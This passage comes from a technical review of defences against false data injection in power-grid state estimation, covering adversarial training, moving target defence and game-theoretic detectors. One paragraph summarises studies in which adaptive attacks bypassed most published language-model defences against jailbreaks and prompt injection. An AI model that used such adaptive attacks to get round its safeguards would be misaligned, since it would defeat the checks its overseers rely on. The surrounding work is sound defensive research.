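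The attacks used three methods from image recognition. The most effective one reported moves in small steps along the gradient and carries part of each step's direction into the next. It reduced macro-F1 to 0.5. Adversarial training raised the score to 0.7, and cleaning the images with an autoencoder raised it to 0.92 or 0.9, depending on the autoencoder's design. The design that scored 0.9 did better on normal images and under stronger attacks. Under stronger attacks, combining adversarial training with cleaning worked best.

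Acharya and colleagues also used the autoencoder to detect tampering, by scoring each image on how much the autoencoder changed it. The better design gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 91% of the time.

These are good results, but they may not hold against an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. Acharya and colleagues do not state in their abstract whether they redesigned the attacks to get through it. An attacker with a copy of both models could treat them as one network and follow the gradient through both. Tramèr and colleagues note that if the cleaning step has no usable gradient, it often works to calculate the gradient as if that step left the input unchanged. It is also unclear whether the altered images correspond to messages that a real device would accept.

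Cleaning is harder to apply to the readings that feed the state estimator. The disguise in a photograph is a faint pattern that does not belong there, but in a grid the false data a and their disguise v add up to another consistent set of false data, so nothing marks which part is the disguise. Li and colleagues tried to train a second network to tell disguised attacks from ordinary false data, but the training never converged. They argue that methods which reconstruct the input will fail for the same reason.

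### Combining several models

A disguise that fools one model often fails on another, so a utility could run several and raise an alarm if enough of them flag an attack. Chen and colleagues train each model in such a group on different data, but they also keep renewing the group. A fixed group is easier to study, and an attacker who has copies of all its members can search for a disguise that lowers their combined score. Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were combinations of models. Hoque and colleagues also succeeded in attacking a random forest, which combined the votes of 300 decision trees.

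Combining tests that measure different things is more promising. Hoque and colleagues paired two tests on the output of an AC state estimator and tried them against consistent false data that the ordinary check could not detect. One test forecasts an angle from its recent trend and adds up the forecast errors. An attacker who knows this can introduce the false shift so slowly that the forecast follows it. The other test does not depend on the speed of the shift. It learns the few patterns in which the estimated voltages and angles normally vary together as demand changes, and measures how far the present estimate lies from any mixture of those patterns.

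On a 118-bus system, with each test aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate, both tests caught every attack that moved the angle by 0.1 degrees or more per time step. At 0.02 degrees per step, the forecasting test caught 14% and the pattern test 48%. Raising an alarm when either test was triggered caught 40%, fewer than the pattern test alone. Two independent tests with 5% false alarms each would together produce almost 10%, so the designer has to make both less sensitive to stay at 5%.

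The attacker in this experiment had adapted to the forecasting test but not to the pattern test. To evade the pattern test, an attacker would have to shift many angles together in a normal-looking pattern. Hoque and colleagues calculate that on a 14-bus system, on average 88% of a shift in a single unknown falls outside the normal patterns, so an attacker would have to give up most of the intended error to hide it. They acknowledge that in earlier work, a coordinated attack on several buses did evade a similar test.

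### Why a new defence needs a new attack

The demand for adaptive tests grew out of a series of failed defences in image recognition. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the early ones. Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker could evade ten proposed methods for spotting altered images. Athalye and colleagues then bypassed seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference. Those seven made the gradient hard to follow without making the model much harder to fool, so they failed against attackers who could work around the obscured gradient.

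Designers responded by attacking their own defences. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they examined thirteen of these defences and broke every one. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and often targeted the one or two components that mattered. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate such testing.

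The same pattern appeared in 2025 with defences for language models. These defences are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers and to stop hidden text from hijacking the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences, combining general search methods with human effort and tuning the attack to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although for the majority, the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Zhan and colleagues also re-tested eight defences that year and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Google researchers tested defences for their Gemini models in the same way in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), attacking each defence with methods that took it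 into account.

These percentages do not apply to power grids, because an attacker can usually try many inputs on a language model and see each answer, while an outsider attacking a utility rarely can. But the order of events is the same, since the utility installs a fixed detector before the intruder designs the attack.

On grid data too, a model can look more robust than it is because it gives attackers no gradient to follow. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so an attacker who needs a gradient has to take one from a substitute model. In experiments by Hoque and colleagues, this kind of attack worked no better than random changes. The forest looked fairly robust until they tried an attacker who queried it directly.

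### Do the laws of physics favour the defender?

These failures may not fully apply to power grids, because they come from fields where the attacker has much more freedom. Grid readings have to obey the laws of power flow. Incomplete knowledge also hurts the attacker. Hoque and colleagues found that an AC state estimator could detect attacks designed with the DC model until the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout. An attacker with partial knowledge was the easiest to catch, because the false data were large and inconsistent.

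Physics does remove a lot of an attacker's freedom to change meter readings. In the 118-bus system used by Li and colleagues, an attacker who controls 75 meters could make 75 independent changes if the readings did not have to be consistent. When they do, the counting rule of Liu and colleagues guarantees only six independent changes. Even so, these attackers reduced the detection rate to below 4%.

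Hoque and colleagues tested the objection on a 14-bus system, with a detector trained on equal numbers of normal and attacked readings. The attacker could use only false data of the form a = Hc. In each of eight rounds, the attacker tried a set of random variations on c and kept the one the detector rated least suspicious as the starting point for the next round. Macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33, which is the score of a detector that labels every reading normal.

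In a harder version, some lines had no meters and the attacker had to keep a meaningful error at a chosen target. The detector found 26% of these attacks. Adversarial training with consistent false data raised the detection rate to 53%, while macro-F1 on untouched data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Hoque and colleagues do not say clearly whether they repeated the search against the retrained detector. If they did not, a new attack might evade it more often.

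Attackers can make large changes to grid readings as long as the false readings are consistent and plausible, whereas changes to a photograph have to be small enough to escape notice. Some defences rely on the changes being small. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities to make it less sensitive to small changes. When Li and colleagues tried distillation, the detection rate was erratic and in one case only 1%.

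Physics therefore helps most when the defender uses it to check something that the attacker cannot easily fake. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly concludes that lasting defences for language models tend to rely on properties that are hard to manipulate. The test for normal patterns of variation partly does this, since evading it limits which errors the attacker can cause.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

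A failed attack in any of these tests does not prove that every attack would fail. A certified bound guarantees that, for a given input, no change smaller than a stated size can alter the model's answer.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced such guarantees to power systems. Their networks judge whether a grid could safely withstand the loss of a line. For an input x₀ that the network calls safe, they solve

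minimise y₁ − y₂ subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

where y₁ and y₂ are the network's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at x, and ε is the largest change allowed in any input. They describe each artificial neuron with an on-off variable, so that a solver can find the true minimum. If the minimum is positive, the network answers "safe" everywhere within that range.

In one test on a 162-bus system, at least 99% of inputs kept their classification under any change of up to 1%. The solver could not finish another check on the full neural network in 50 minutes, but it needed only about 22 seconds after the researchers removed 80% of the network's connections, which hardly affected accuracy. On a 9-bus system, the researchers also used the method to find 1,152 inputs that fooled the neural network, and retrained it on them with the correct answers. Accuracy on new data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, so training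 on such examples does not always make a model worse on normal data.

The guarantee covers only the network's consistency. A network can give the same wrong answer across the whole range, and it cannot verify that the readings it received were genuine. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) applies a related check to an AI agent that chooses defensive actions, by calculating all the outputs the agent could produce for a range of inputs and looking for unsafe ones.

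Randomised smoothing also provides a certificate and works with larger models. With two classes, if a share p of the noisy copies receives the winning label, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can reverse the vote, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 0.23. The defender can only estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

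*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to network traffic. In its tests, the detector resisted attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. But the attacks were built using a substitute model, and they limited the change to each reading separately, while the certificates limit the combined (Euclidean) size of all the changes. Shifting 186 readings by 0.01 each produces a combined change of about 0.14.

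A certificate for a detector of false data would face a more basic limit. Suppose the detector correctly flags z + a, the genuine readings plus the false data, and the defender wants a guarantee that adding a disguise v will not hide the attack. The guarantee cannot cover disguises as large as a, because v = −a restores the genuine readings, which the detector should call normal. In the three-bus example, where a = (−0.1, 0, 0.1), it can cover only disguises smaller than about 0.14, the size of a. Li and colleagues found disguises at least about half as large as the total false data, so a certificate might not cover them. A certificate around genuine readings can even help the attacker, because it guarantees that the detector will miss every attack smaller than the certified size.

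## Does changing the grid or the detector keep attackers behind?

An attacker has time to study a fixed defence. In a moving target defence, the operator repeatedly changes the grid, the data paths or the detector to try to make the attacker's knowledge out of date. In one version, the operator alters the electrical properties of transmission lines, which changes the table H. In another, the operator uses a pool of detectors instead of one and keeps renewing the pool. Utilities could also vary which meters feed the state estimator, change network addresses or add decoy devices. *ROAM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to optimise a moving target defence for power grids. Researchers have applied the same idea to detectors of network traffic.

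### Changing the lines

Some transmission lines carry small devices called D-FACTS (distributed flexible AC transmission systems), which adjust the line's reactance. Engineers designed them to stabilise the grid and also use them to reduce power losses (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*). Studies typically assume that they can raise or lower a line's reactance by 20% to 50%.

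Suppose the three-bus grid has such a device on the line from bus 1 to bus 2, and the operator raises that line's reactance from 0.1 to 0.125. The first row of H changes from (−10, 0) to (−8, 0), and 1.25 times the flow from 1 to 2, plus the flow from 2 to 3, must now equal the flow from 1 to 3. An attacker who has missed the change still sends the old false data for bus 2, a = (−0.1, 0, 0.1). This changes the left side of the equation by −0.125 + 0.1 = −0.025 and leaves the right side as it was, so the readings no longer satisfy the equation.

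The disagreement leaves a residual of only about 0.013, though, while the meters typically err by 0.01 and the alarm threshold is 0.02. The alarm would go off about 25% of the time, compared with 5% without an attack. Raising the reactance by half, to 0.15, would increase the residual to about 0.024 and the detection rate to about 66%.

The matching attack on bus 3 still goes undetected. To make that bus's angle look 0.01 radians higher, the attacker sends a = (0, −0.1, −0.1). Both sides of the new rule fall by 0.1, so the residual does not change, however far the operator adjusts the line from 1 to 2. The adjustment changes only that line's behaviour, and the attack does not alter that line's reading. A device on the line from 1 to 3 instead would reveal the attack on bus 3 but not the one on bus 2.

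Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found the same pattern on a grid with four buses. They raised the reactance of its four lines by 20%, one line at a time, and tried two attacks against each change. Every change exposed one attack and left the other with a residual of zero.

### How much does a change expose?

On the three-bus grid, some attacks still work however H is changed. The attacks that pass under the old H form a plane in three-dimensional space, and those that pass under the new H′ form another. Both planes go through the origin, so they share at least a line, and any attack on that line passes under both.

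The rank measure counts the surviving attacks. If there are n unknown angles, the number of independent old attacks that still pass is

2n − rank([H H′])

where [H H′] is the two tables side by side and the rank is the number of independent columns. On the three-bus grid, n is 2 and the rank cannot exceed 3, so at least one attack survives. Researchers call a change "complete" if the rank reaches 2n, which leaves no survivors.

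Few real grids can expose every attack by adjusting their lines. Xu, Jaimoukh and Teng (2021), in *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids*, prove that this requires at least twice as many lines as unknown angles. The standard 14-bus system has 20 lines and 13 unknown angles, so at least six independent attacks survive any change. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports that the size of the adjustments hardly affects how many independent attacks survive, so it focuses on choosing which lines to adjust.

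The rank does not show how visible the exposed attacks are. For this, researchers use principal angles, which measure how far apart the two sets of consistent readings lie. The smallest principal angle θ satisfies

cos θ = max |uᵀv|

where u ranges over all directions in the old set and v over all directions in the new one, each scaled to length 1. An angle of zero means that the sets share a direction, so at least one attack survives. An angle of 90 degrees means that every old attack leaves a residual as large as itself. In the three-bus example, the smallest angle is zero and the planes are tilted by about 6 degrees, so no old attack can leave a residual larger than about 11% of its own size.

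The angle matters because an attack that barely leaves the new set counts as exposed under the rank measure, but its residual may be lost among ordinary meter errors. Xu and colleagues prove that the smallest angle determines the detection rate for the hardest-to-detect attack. They also show that very small attacks escape detection after any change, because an attack's residual cannot exceed the attack's own size. The bus 2 attack in the example would have to shift the flows by about 28 megawatts, instead of 10, before the alarm detected it 95% of the time.

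Early designs chose reactances at random. Lakshminarayana and Yau tested 500 random changes on the 14-bus system, all within 2% of the cheapest setting. Fewer than 10% of these changes gave nine out of ten attacks a detection probability of at least 0.9. When they instead chose changes that produced a large angle, 97% of attacks had a detection probability above 0.95. The false-alarm rate was 0.05%, or about nine false alarms a day at one decision every 5 seconds.

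However, they drew their test attacks at random. Random attacks almost never fall exactly in a surviving direction, but a real attacker can aim for one. At least six attacks survive on the 14-bus system, so the smallest angle there is always zero. The reported angles of up to 0.45 radians must therefore measure the general separation between the sets, which predicts how a random attack will do but not the worst case.

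An attacker could do this without learning the current settings, because any attack that leaves the flow unchanged on every line with a device will pass under all settings, as the attack on bus 3 did. With devices on six lines of the 14-bus system, as in these tests, at least seven independent attacks do this. The attacker only has to know where the devices are. A utility can prevent this by putting devices on a set of lines that together connect every bus, which would take 13 lines here. Some attack would still pass under each setting, but it would change with the setting, so the attacker would have to know the current setting to find it.

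### Changing the detector

Chen and colleagues combined reactance changes with a changing pool of neural networks. They start by training a base model on 5,000 sets of normal readings and 5,000 sets with false data of the form a = Hc. They then build the pool in four steps:

1. They make ten copies of the base model and shift each copy's weights at random by up to 10%.
2. They retrain each copy on attacks of a different size, up to six times as large as those the base model learned from. This restores the accuracy lost in the first step and makes the copies differ from one another.
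3. They give some of the copies adversarial training, because the copies have all learned from similar normal readings and may still share weaknesses.
4. They put the pool into service, where it decides by majority vote, and replace it with a new one at regular intervals.

When they add reactance changes, they first retrain the base model for the new H′ and then make the copies from it. Meta-learning speeds up the retraining by preparing a starting model offline that can adapt to a new setting from a few examples.

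The tests used simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses, where demand at each bus varied between 80% and 120% of its usual level. The attacker could falsify up to half of the unknowns that describe the grid's state, then searched for the smallest disguise that would fool the base model and still pass the ordinary check. The table shows results on the 14-bus system for the smallest of four attack sizes, which was the hardest to detect. The angle is the separation, in radians, that the reactance change had to achieve.

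| Defence | Angle | Disguised attacks detected | Training time | Increase in generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool alone, six models adversarially trained | none | 94.2% | 3,832 s | 0 |
| Ordinary check with reactance changes | 0.4 | over 99% | 0 | 1.6% |
| One retrained model with reactance changes | 0.4 | over 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Pool with reactance changes, no adversarial training | 0.35 | over 99% | 1,092 s | 0.96% |
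| Pool with reactance changes, one model adversarially trained | 0.15 | over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

Combining the pool with small reactance changes achieves the same detection rate as large reactance changes, at about a sixteenth of the operating cost. Neither part would do this alone. With an angle of only 0.15, reactance changes without the pool detected 9% of disguised attacks on the 14-bus system, 2% on the 30-bus system and 5% on the 118-bus system. The combination detected over 99% on all three.

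These results depend heavily on what the attacker did not know. The attacker had the old H and a full copy of the base model, but not the new reactances, the retrained base model or any model in the pool. Chen and colleagues also tested four fixed defences, including adversarial training and defensive distillation, and none of them detected any of the disguised attacks. But in that comparison the attacker had the latest parameters of each fixed defence. The gap between 0% and 99% therefore mostly measures the benefit of keeping the attacker's knowledge out of date. An equivalent test would give the attacker a current copy of the pool, and these results do not show that the pool would resist such an attacker.

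Some attacks survive here too. The simulated 14-bus grid had reactance-changing devices on seven lines, so at least six independent attacks avoid all of them. The reactance changes don't help against these attacks, so the utility depends on the pool.

### Can the attacker catch up?

An attacker who keeps reading the measurements can learn the new settings. In earlier work, an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 sets of readings to learn a 14-bus grid well enough to pass the ordinary check. Lakshminarayana and Yau assume readings 5 to 10 seconds apart, estimate from this that learning would take a few hours, and suggest changing the reactances every hour.

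This leaves a thin margin, because at the fast end of those ranges 500 readings take only about 42 minutes. But the estimate assumes that each set of readings is independent of the last. Real demand changes slowly, so consecutive readings contain much of the same information, and a real attacker would probably need longer. A larger grid also gives the attacker more to learn.

Attackers also do not have to start again after every change. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that they can still learn something useful about a system that keeps changing. In power grids, the usual methods for choosing settings make this easier because they calculate the single best setting for the current demand, so similar demand later produces nearly the same setting.

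*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses a 118-bus system to test an attacker who exploits this. The attacker records readings over many changes and trains an autoencoder on them to learn what consistent readings look like. The more readings the attacker collected, the fewer attacks the ordinary check detected. Detection fell most steeply when the operator used the usual method.

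Xiao and Weng's remedy is a generative model that proposes several good settings for the same demand, from which the operator picks one at random. With five candidates, detection still fell as the attacker collected more readings, but it stayed substantially higher than without this remedy. They leave for future work the case of an attacker who recognises recurring settings and learns each one separately.

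Attackers can also notice that the defence is active by running the ordinary check themselves, using the old H on genuine readings. In the three-bus example, if the line from 1 to 2 carries 50 megawatts, the genuine readings break the old rule by 0.125 and leave a residual of about 0.07, well above the threshold of 0.02. A cautious attacker would then hold back and collect more data. This delay helps the defender if the next change comes before the attacker is ready.

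Some designs are meant to hide the change from the attacker, so that the attacker keeps using old knowledge and sets off an alarm. Researchers call this property hiddenness. The operator changes several reactances together so that the power flows stay the same and the old H still seems to fit. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that a hidden change cannot expose every attack and may not stay hidden once the flows shift with demand.

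For the pool of detectors, the main danger is that a disguise made for one model also works on others. Chen and colleagues measure this with a transfer rate, the share of disguised attacks evading one model that also evade another. As they added models, the transfer rate fell and detection improved, but the gains from adversarial training levelled off at about six of the ten models. All the models descend from the same base model, which limits how different they can be. Chen and colleagues also cite malware detection research that found such pools remain vulnerable to some attacks. An attacker could use the standard method against random defences, building a pool in the same way and searching for a disguise that fools most of it. Chen and colleagues do not report testing this.

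Renewing the pool also takes time. For the 118-bus system with the AC model, training ten models took about 79 minutes, and adversarial training added about 16 minutes for each model chosen for it. A pool with one adversarially trained model would therefore take about 95 minutes, too long for an hourly change. The operator can prepare the next pool while the current one is in service, and could train the models in parallel on more computers.

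All of this depends on the new settings staying secret. Lakshminarayana and Yau propose encrypting the commands to the devices. This is easier than encrypting every meter reading, because the commands go out only about once an hour, to a few devices, and are not urgent. But the control centre also needs the new reactances to run its state estimator, so an intruder who can read the centre's grid model does not have to relearn them.

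### What does it cost to alter a live grid?

Operators normally set reactances and generator outputs to meet demand as cheaply as possible, so a change made for security usually raises costs. Lakshminarayana and Yau measured this on the 14-bus system with a day of demand data from New York. At 6 p.m., making 80% of attacks detectable with a probability of at least 0.9 raised the cost of generation by 0.96%, and making 90% detectable raised it by 2.31%. The increase was small when demand was low because the lines had spare capacity. When demand is high, a change in the flows can push a line to its limit, and the operator then has to use more expensive generators.

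They compare this cost to an insurance premium, since the utility pays it whether or not anyone attacks. Earlier studies found that an undetected attack could raise generation costs by up to 28% and disconnect lines. On generation costs alone, a premium of 2.31% would pay for itself only if such an attack would otherwise be under way about 8% of the time, or 30 days a year. At the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues achieved, the break-even point is about 31 hours a year. The more expensive versions therefore make sense only if they prevent blackouts or equipment damage.

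Better methods of choosing the settings can also reduce the cost. On the 118-bus system, Xiao and Weng's generative model raised generation costs by an average of $1,700 an hour, compared with $5,300 for the cost-benefit method. It also detected 98.5% of the attacks based on the old grid, compared with 95.7%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. On the 300-bus system, the increase was $5,400 an hour with the generative model and $18,600 with the cost-benefit method. About 6% of the settings the model proposed for the 118-bus system had no workable power flow, so an operator would have to check each one before using it.

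These figures exclude the cost of buying and maintaining the devices, which Chen and colleagues treat as negligible because the utility already has them. The cost might not be negligible for a utility that had to buy more devices to cover every bus. The devices are also used for other purposes, so some may be unavailable when a change is due. When Xiao and Weng made 20% of the devices unavailable at random, the cost-benefit method's single setting was still usable in about 25% of cases, and at least one of the generative model's five candidates was usable in about 80%.

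Frequent adjustment could also wear out the devices, so one option is to make changes only when an attack is suspected. In *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022), a learned detector checks the readings, and its alarms trigger a change in the reactances. After the change, the residual is likely to rise if the attack is real, while the readings still agree if the alarm was false. According to Lakshminarayana and colleagues, this greatly reduces the number of changes and false alarms. But an attacker who evades the learned detector never triggers the change, so this version gives up much of the protection against adaptive attackers.

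Operators may also be reluctant to change a working grid for security. Supporters reply that the devices already adjust power flows in normal operation, and that a change every hour is infrequent when generator output is routinely recalculated every 5 to 10 minutes. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* adds that operators are more likely to accept a check based on a model of the grid than a learned detector, because they can understand how such a check works. The change also causes no extra false alarms, as long as the state estimator uses the new reactances.

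There is little evidence on whether operators find these arguments convincing. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that nobody has properly studied operators' views and that field demonstrations are lacking. Most studies compare the grid before a change with the grid after it has settled, so little is known about brief swings in voltage or frequency during the change. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that detectors tested only in idealised models often fail when exposed to real noise, delays and protection equipment. A utility that does not want to alter its lines could still renew its pool of detectors, which changes only software, or use decoy devices that send false measurements to mislead an intruder.

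## Can a defence be trained against an attacker that keeps learning?

Most of the defences so far prepare for attacks that their designers chose in advance. A moving target defence makes the attacker's knowledge outdated, but the rule it follows usually stays the same when the attacker changes tactics. In co-evolution, the designer trains an attacker and a defender in turn, each against the other's latest version. Both are programs, and the attacker can try thousands of attacks in a simulator without harming a real grid. Adversarial training also alternates between attack and defence, but it searches for a separate disguise for each training example, whereas co-evolution trains an attacker that keeps learning from one attempt to the next.

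### A game with two detectors

Suppose a utility can run one of two detectors, D1 or D2, and an attacker can use one of two attacks, A or B. (Running both at once would require making each detector less sensitive to keep the false-alarm rate the same.) The table gives the chance that each detector catches each attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 95% | 40% |
| D2 | 50% | 90% |

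If the utility runs D1, the attacker does best with B. The utility's best reply to B is D2, the attacker's best reply to D2 is A, and the utility's best reply to A is D1, so the cycle repeats without end. The cycle also misleads the utility, which measures 95% or 90% detection each time it changes detector, before the attacker switches attacks and detection falls to 40% or 50%.

The utility can do better by choosing at random. If it runs D1 with probability p, it detects attack A with probability 0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) and attack B with probability 0.40p + 0.90(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 0.42, and both are then about 69%. The attacker gains nothing by switching, so the utility is sure of 69%, compared with 40% if it always runs D1 and 50% if it always runs D2. In general, the defender looks for the mixture p that achieves

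max over p of min over j of Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ

where Mᵢⱼ is the chance that detector i catches attack j. The attacker has a matching strategy, which is to use A about 53% of the time. This holds detection to 69% whatever the utility does.

The guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing which detector is running. An attacker who can tell will pick the right attack every time and bring detection back to 40% or 50%. Real defenders also have far too many options to list in a table, so researchers train neural networks to search for good strategies. Training each side against the other's latest version produces a series of best replies, and the method itself doesn't prevent the two sides from cycling through the same strategies.

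### A defender that shuffles sensor labels

*ROAM* applies co-evolution to a moving target defence for phasor measurement units. The units' readings reach the control centre through a phasor data concentrator, which swaps the identity labels on some readings. Machine learning controls the swaps, and the control centre reverses them. An attacker who changes the reading labelled as sensor 5 may therefore be changing sensor 12's. False readings that the attacker had matched to one another then end up in the wrong places, and ordinary bad-data detection is likely to flag the inconsistency.

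The control centre can restore the order in two ways. It can use a seed, which is a secret random number that determines the shuffle and is shared with the concentrator. On a 14-bus grid this takes less than 2 milliseconds. Or it can use a model to predict what each sensor should read and an optimiser to match the arriving readings to the predictions. This needs no secret but takes about 90 milliseconds.

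A reinforcement-learning agent runs the defence. At each step it observes a window of recent estimates of the grid's state, typically ten, and chooses

- the share of sensors to shuffle, from 25% to 80%;
- which sensors these are;
- the share of them to restore with the seed, from 10% to 90%, leaving the rest to prediction.

The agent then receives the reward

w₁D − w₂A − w₃C − w₄L

where D is the share of falsified sensors that bad-data detection flags, A is the share of false readings that still reach their intended sensors, C is the share of sensors shuffled and L is the delay. The weights w set the balance between security and cost. The main version of the agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each choice and picks the highest. The designers also tested a version trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the agent's behaviour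 directly in small steps.

The attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent as well. It sees the same grid states and the two percentages that the defender last chose, but not which sensors were shuffled. It selects between 3 and 30 sensors and a false value for each. Its reward is

2E − 1.5D + A − 0.3(n/30)

where E is the error it causes and n is the number of sensors it attacks. Training alternates between the two sides:

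1. The defender trains on 1,000 prepared attacks, and the designers freeze it.
2. The attacker trains for 10,000 steps against the frozen defender.
3. The designers freeze the attacker and train the defender further against it.
4. They freeze the improved defender and train the attacker against it again.

The attacker moves last, so the final test of a defence is against an attacker that has adapted to the finished version. Most of the studies in earlier sections used a less strict test.

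### Few stealthy attacks, but large errors

The table compares the main version's results against the learning attacker with its results on 500 prepared attacks kept out of training. Both are averages over 50 test runs.

| Grid | Stealthy, prepared attacks | Stealthy, learning attacker | Error, prepared attacks | Error, learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 2.16% | 2.57% | 14.6% | 38.2% |
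| 57-bus | 2.91% | 1.78% | 31.9% | 57.8% |
| 118-bus | 1.70% | 1.14% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

On the two larger grids, the learning attacker was less stealthy than the prepared attacks. But on all three grids it caused much larger errors in the operator's estimate of the grid's state, about four times as large on the 118-bus system. The attacker's reward gives more weight to causing errors than to avoiding detection, which helps explain this result. The attacker seems to have learned to do damage even when it was caught. An attacker rewarded mainly for stealth might have produced different results.

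The low stealth figures matter because operators are worst off when they trust a false picture of the grid, as they did in Ohio in 2003. If an alarm warns them, they can at least fall back on telephone calls and manual checks.

The errors matter because an alarm does not restore the correct readings. *ROAM* measures the error at the targeted sensors as the difference between the recovered and genuine readings, relative to the size of the genuine ones. Operators could hardly use readings with errors of 38% or 58% to decide whether a line was close to its limit. An attacker who only wants to deprive the control room of usable readings during a storm or heatwave does not need to avoid detection.

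The definition of "stealthy" also makes the defence look better. An attack counts as stealthy only if the false reading reaches the intended sensor and bad-data detection misses it. An undetected false reading on the wrong sensor does not count, although it still corrupts the data. Bad-data detection missed 7.5% of all falsified sensors on the 14-bus grid, 6.2% on the 57-bus grid and 7.9% on the 118-bus grid.

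On the 57-bus grid, the PPO version had an error of 38.5%, compared with 57.8% for the main version. The designers interpret this as greater robustness, but the comparison favours PPO because the attacker had trained only against the main version.

The designers also ran the main version on a real-time simulator of the 118-bus grid with 18 virtual measurement units and one physical unit. The defence neutralised 290 of 342 attacked sets of readings, or about 85%. The test is a useful check that the shuffling works at the speed of real equipment, but its attack followed a fixed plan.

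### A stolen key and other excluded attackers

Shuffling can help an attacker who gets the seed. In tests of an older scheme that relied entirely on the seed, 30.6% of attacks on the 14-bus grid were stealthy without shuffling. Shuffling 20% of the sensors reduced this to 12.7% when the seed was secret, but raised it to 46.2% when the seed was compromised. In the compromised case, the control centre put the readings back in the wrong order, which happened to move false values to the sensors the attacker had wanted to hit. When every sensor was shuffled, 5.5% of attacks were stealthy with a compromised seed and 0.9% with a secret one.

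*ROAM* restores some shuffled sensors by prediction instead of with the seed, so that a stolen seed affects only the others. It leaves a full test of this to future work. In training, the agent learned to use the seed for about 88% of the shuffled sensors on the 14-bus and 118-bus grids and 69% on the 57-bus grid. This is sensible when the agent is penalised for delay and the seed is never stolen, but it leaves most of the shuffled readings dependent on the seed. The agent also shuffles 70% to 75% of sensors, which should avoid the worst damage. In the older scheme with a compromised seed, 17.9% of attacks were stealthy at 60% shuffling and 8.7% at 80%.

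Apart from that test, the threat model excludes attackers who can break into the channel that carries the seed or tamper with the measurement units. It also excludes attackers who can work out the whole shuffle in the 17 to 33 milliseconds between two sets of readings. The designers argue that such speed is unrealistic because the control centre itself needs 17 to 92 milliseconds to match only some of the readings. However, the shuffle changed only every 3 seconds in the real-time test, so an attacker who solved it in a tenth of a second might be able to use the answer for the rest of that interval.

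Another weakness of the simulated attacker is that it chooses a false value for each sensor separately, and nothing in its design makes the values consistent in the way that a = Hc does. It has to learn consistency by trial and error, from the penalty for being detected. It may therefore be easier to defend against than a person who has read the literature published since 2009.

### Guessing what kind of attacker it is

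A defender can also plan for several kinds of attacker and work out which one it is facing. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States designed such a defence in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026). A virtual power plant is a business that coordinates many small generators, batteries and other devices as if they were one power station. It usually does not own the local network or know its layout, so it cannot run a state estimator.

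The defence makes small secret changes to the output of some devices and looks for the effect on the voltage at others. For changes ΔP in active power and ΔQ in reactive power (the part that flows back and forth and supports the voltage), the expected change in voltage is

ΔV = x₁ΔP + x₂ΔQ + e

where the defender estimates x₁ and x₂ from earlier responses and e is noise. If the expected pattern is missing from the measurements, someone may have replaced them, altered the commands to the devices or blocked the messages.

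Larger secret changes are easier to detect but disturb the voltage more, so the defender has to decide how large to make them. The defender's model of an attacker has five quantities: the type of attack, its aggressiveness a, its stealth s, its starting time and how quickly it builds up. The strength of the attack is a(1 − s). The defender does not know these values, so it keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it after each episode from the detector's output. It then solves a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker chooses the best reply. The defender picks the changes that give the best average result over the attackers it considers possible.

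A reinforcement-learning agent receives this recommendation and adjusts it to the latest voltages. The agent's reward falls as it moves further from the recommendation, makes larger changes or disturbs the voltage more. Algikar and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium and bound how much the defender can lose through wrong beliefs and departures from the recommendation. They do not prove that the training as a whole converges.

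The researchers tested the defence on a 13-bus distribution network with seven devices and a 123-bus network with 62. The defender had to identify whether the attack under way involved false data, altered commands or blocked messages. In the test they call adaptive, the attacker's profile drifted from one episode to the next. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten runs, for two standard reinforcement-learning methods (TD3 and PPO), each with and without guidance from the game.

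| Defender | 13-bus | 123-bus |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 0.571 | 0.513 |
| TD3 with the game | 0.650 | 0.696 |
| PPO alone | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| PPO with the game | 0.572 | 0.649 |
| Random changes, no learning | 0.606 | 0.502 |

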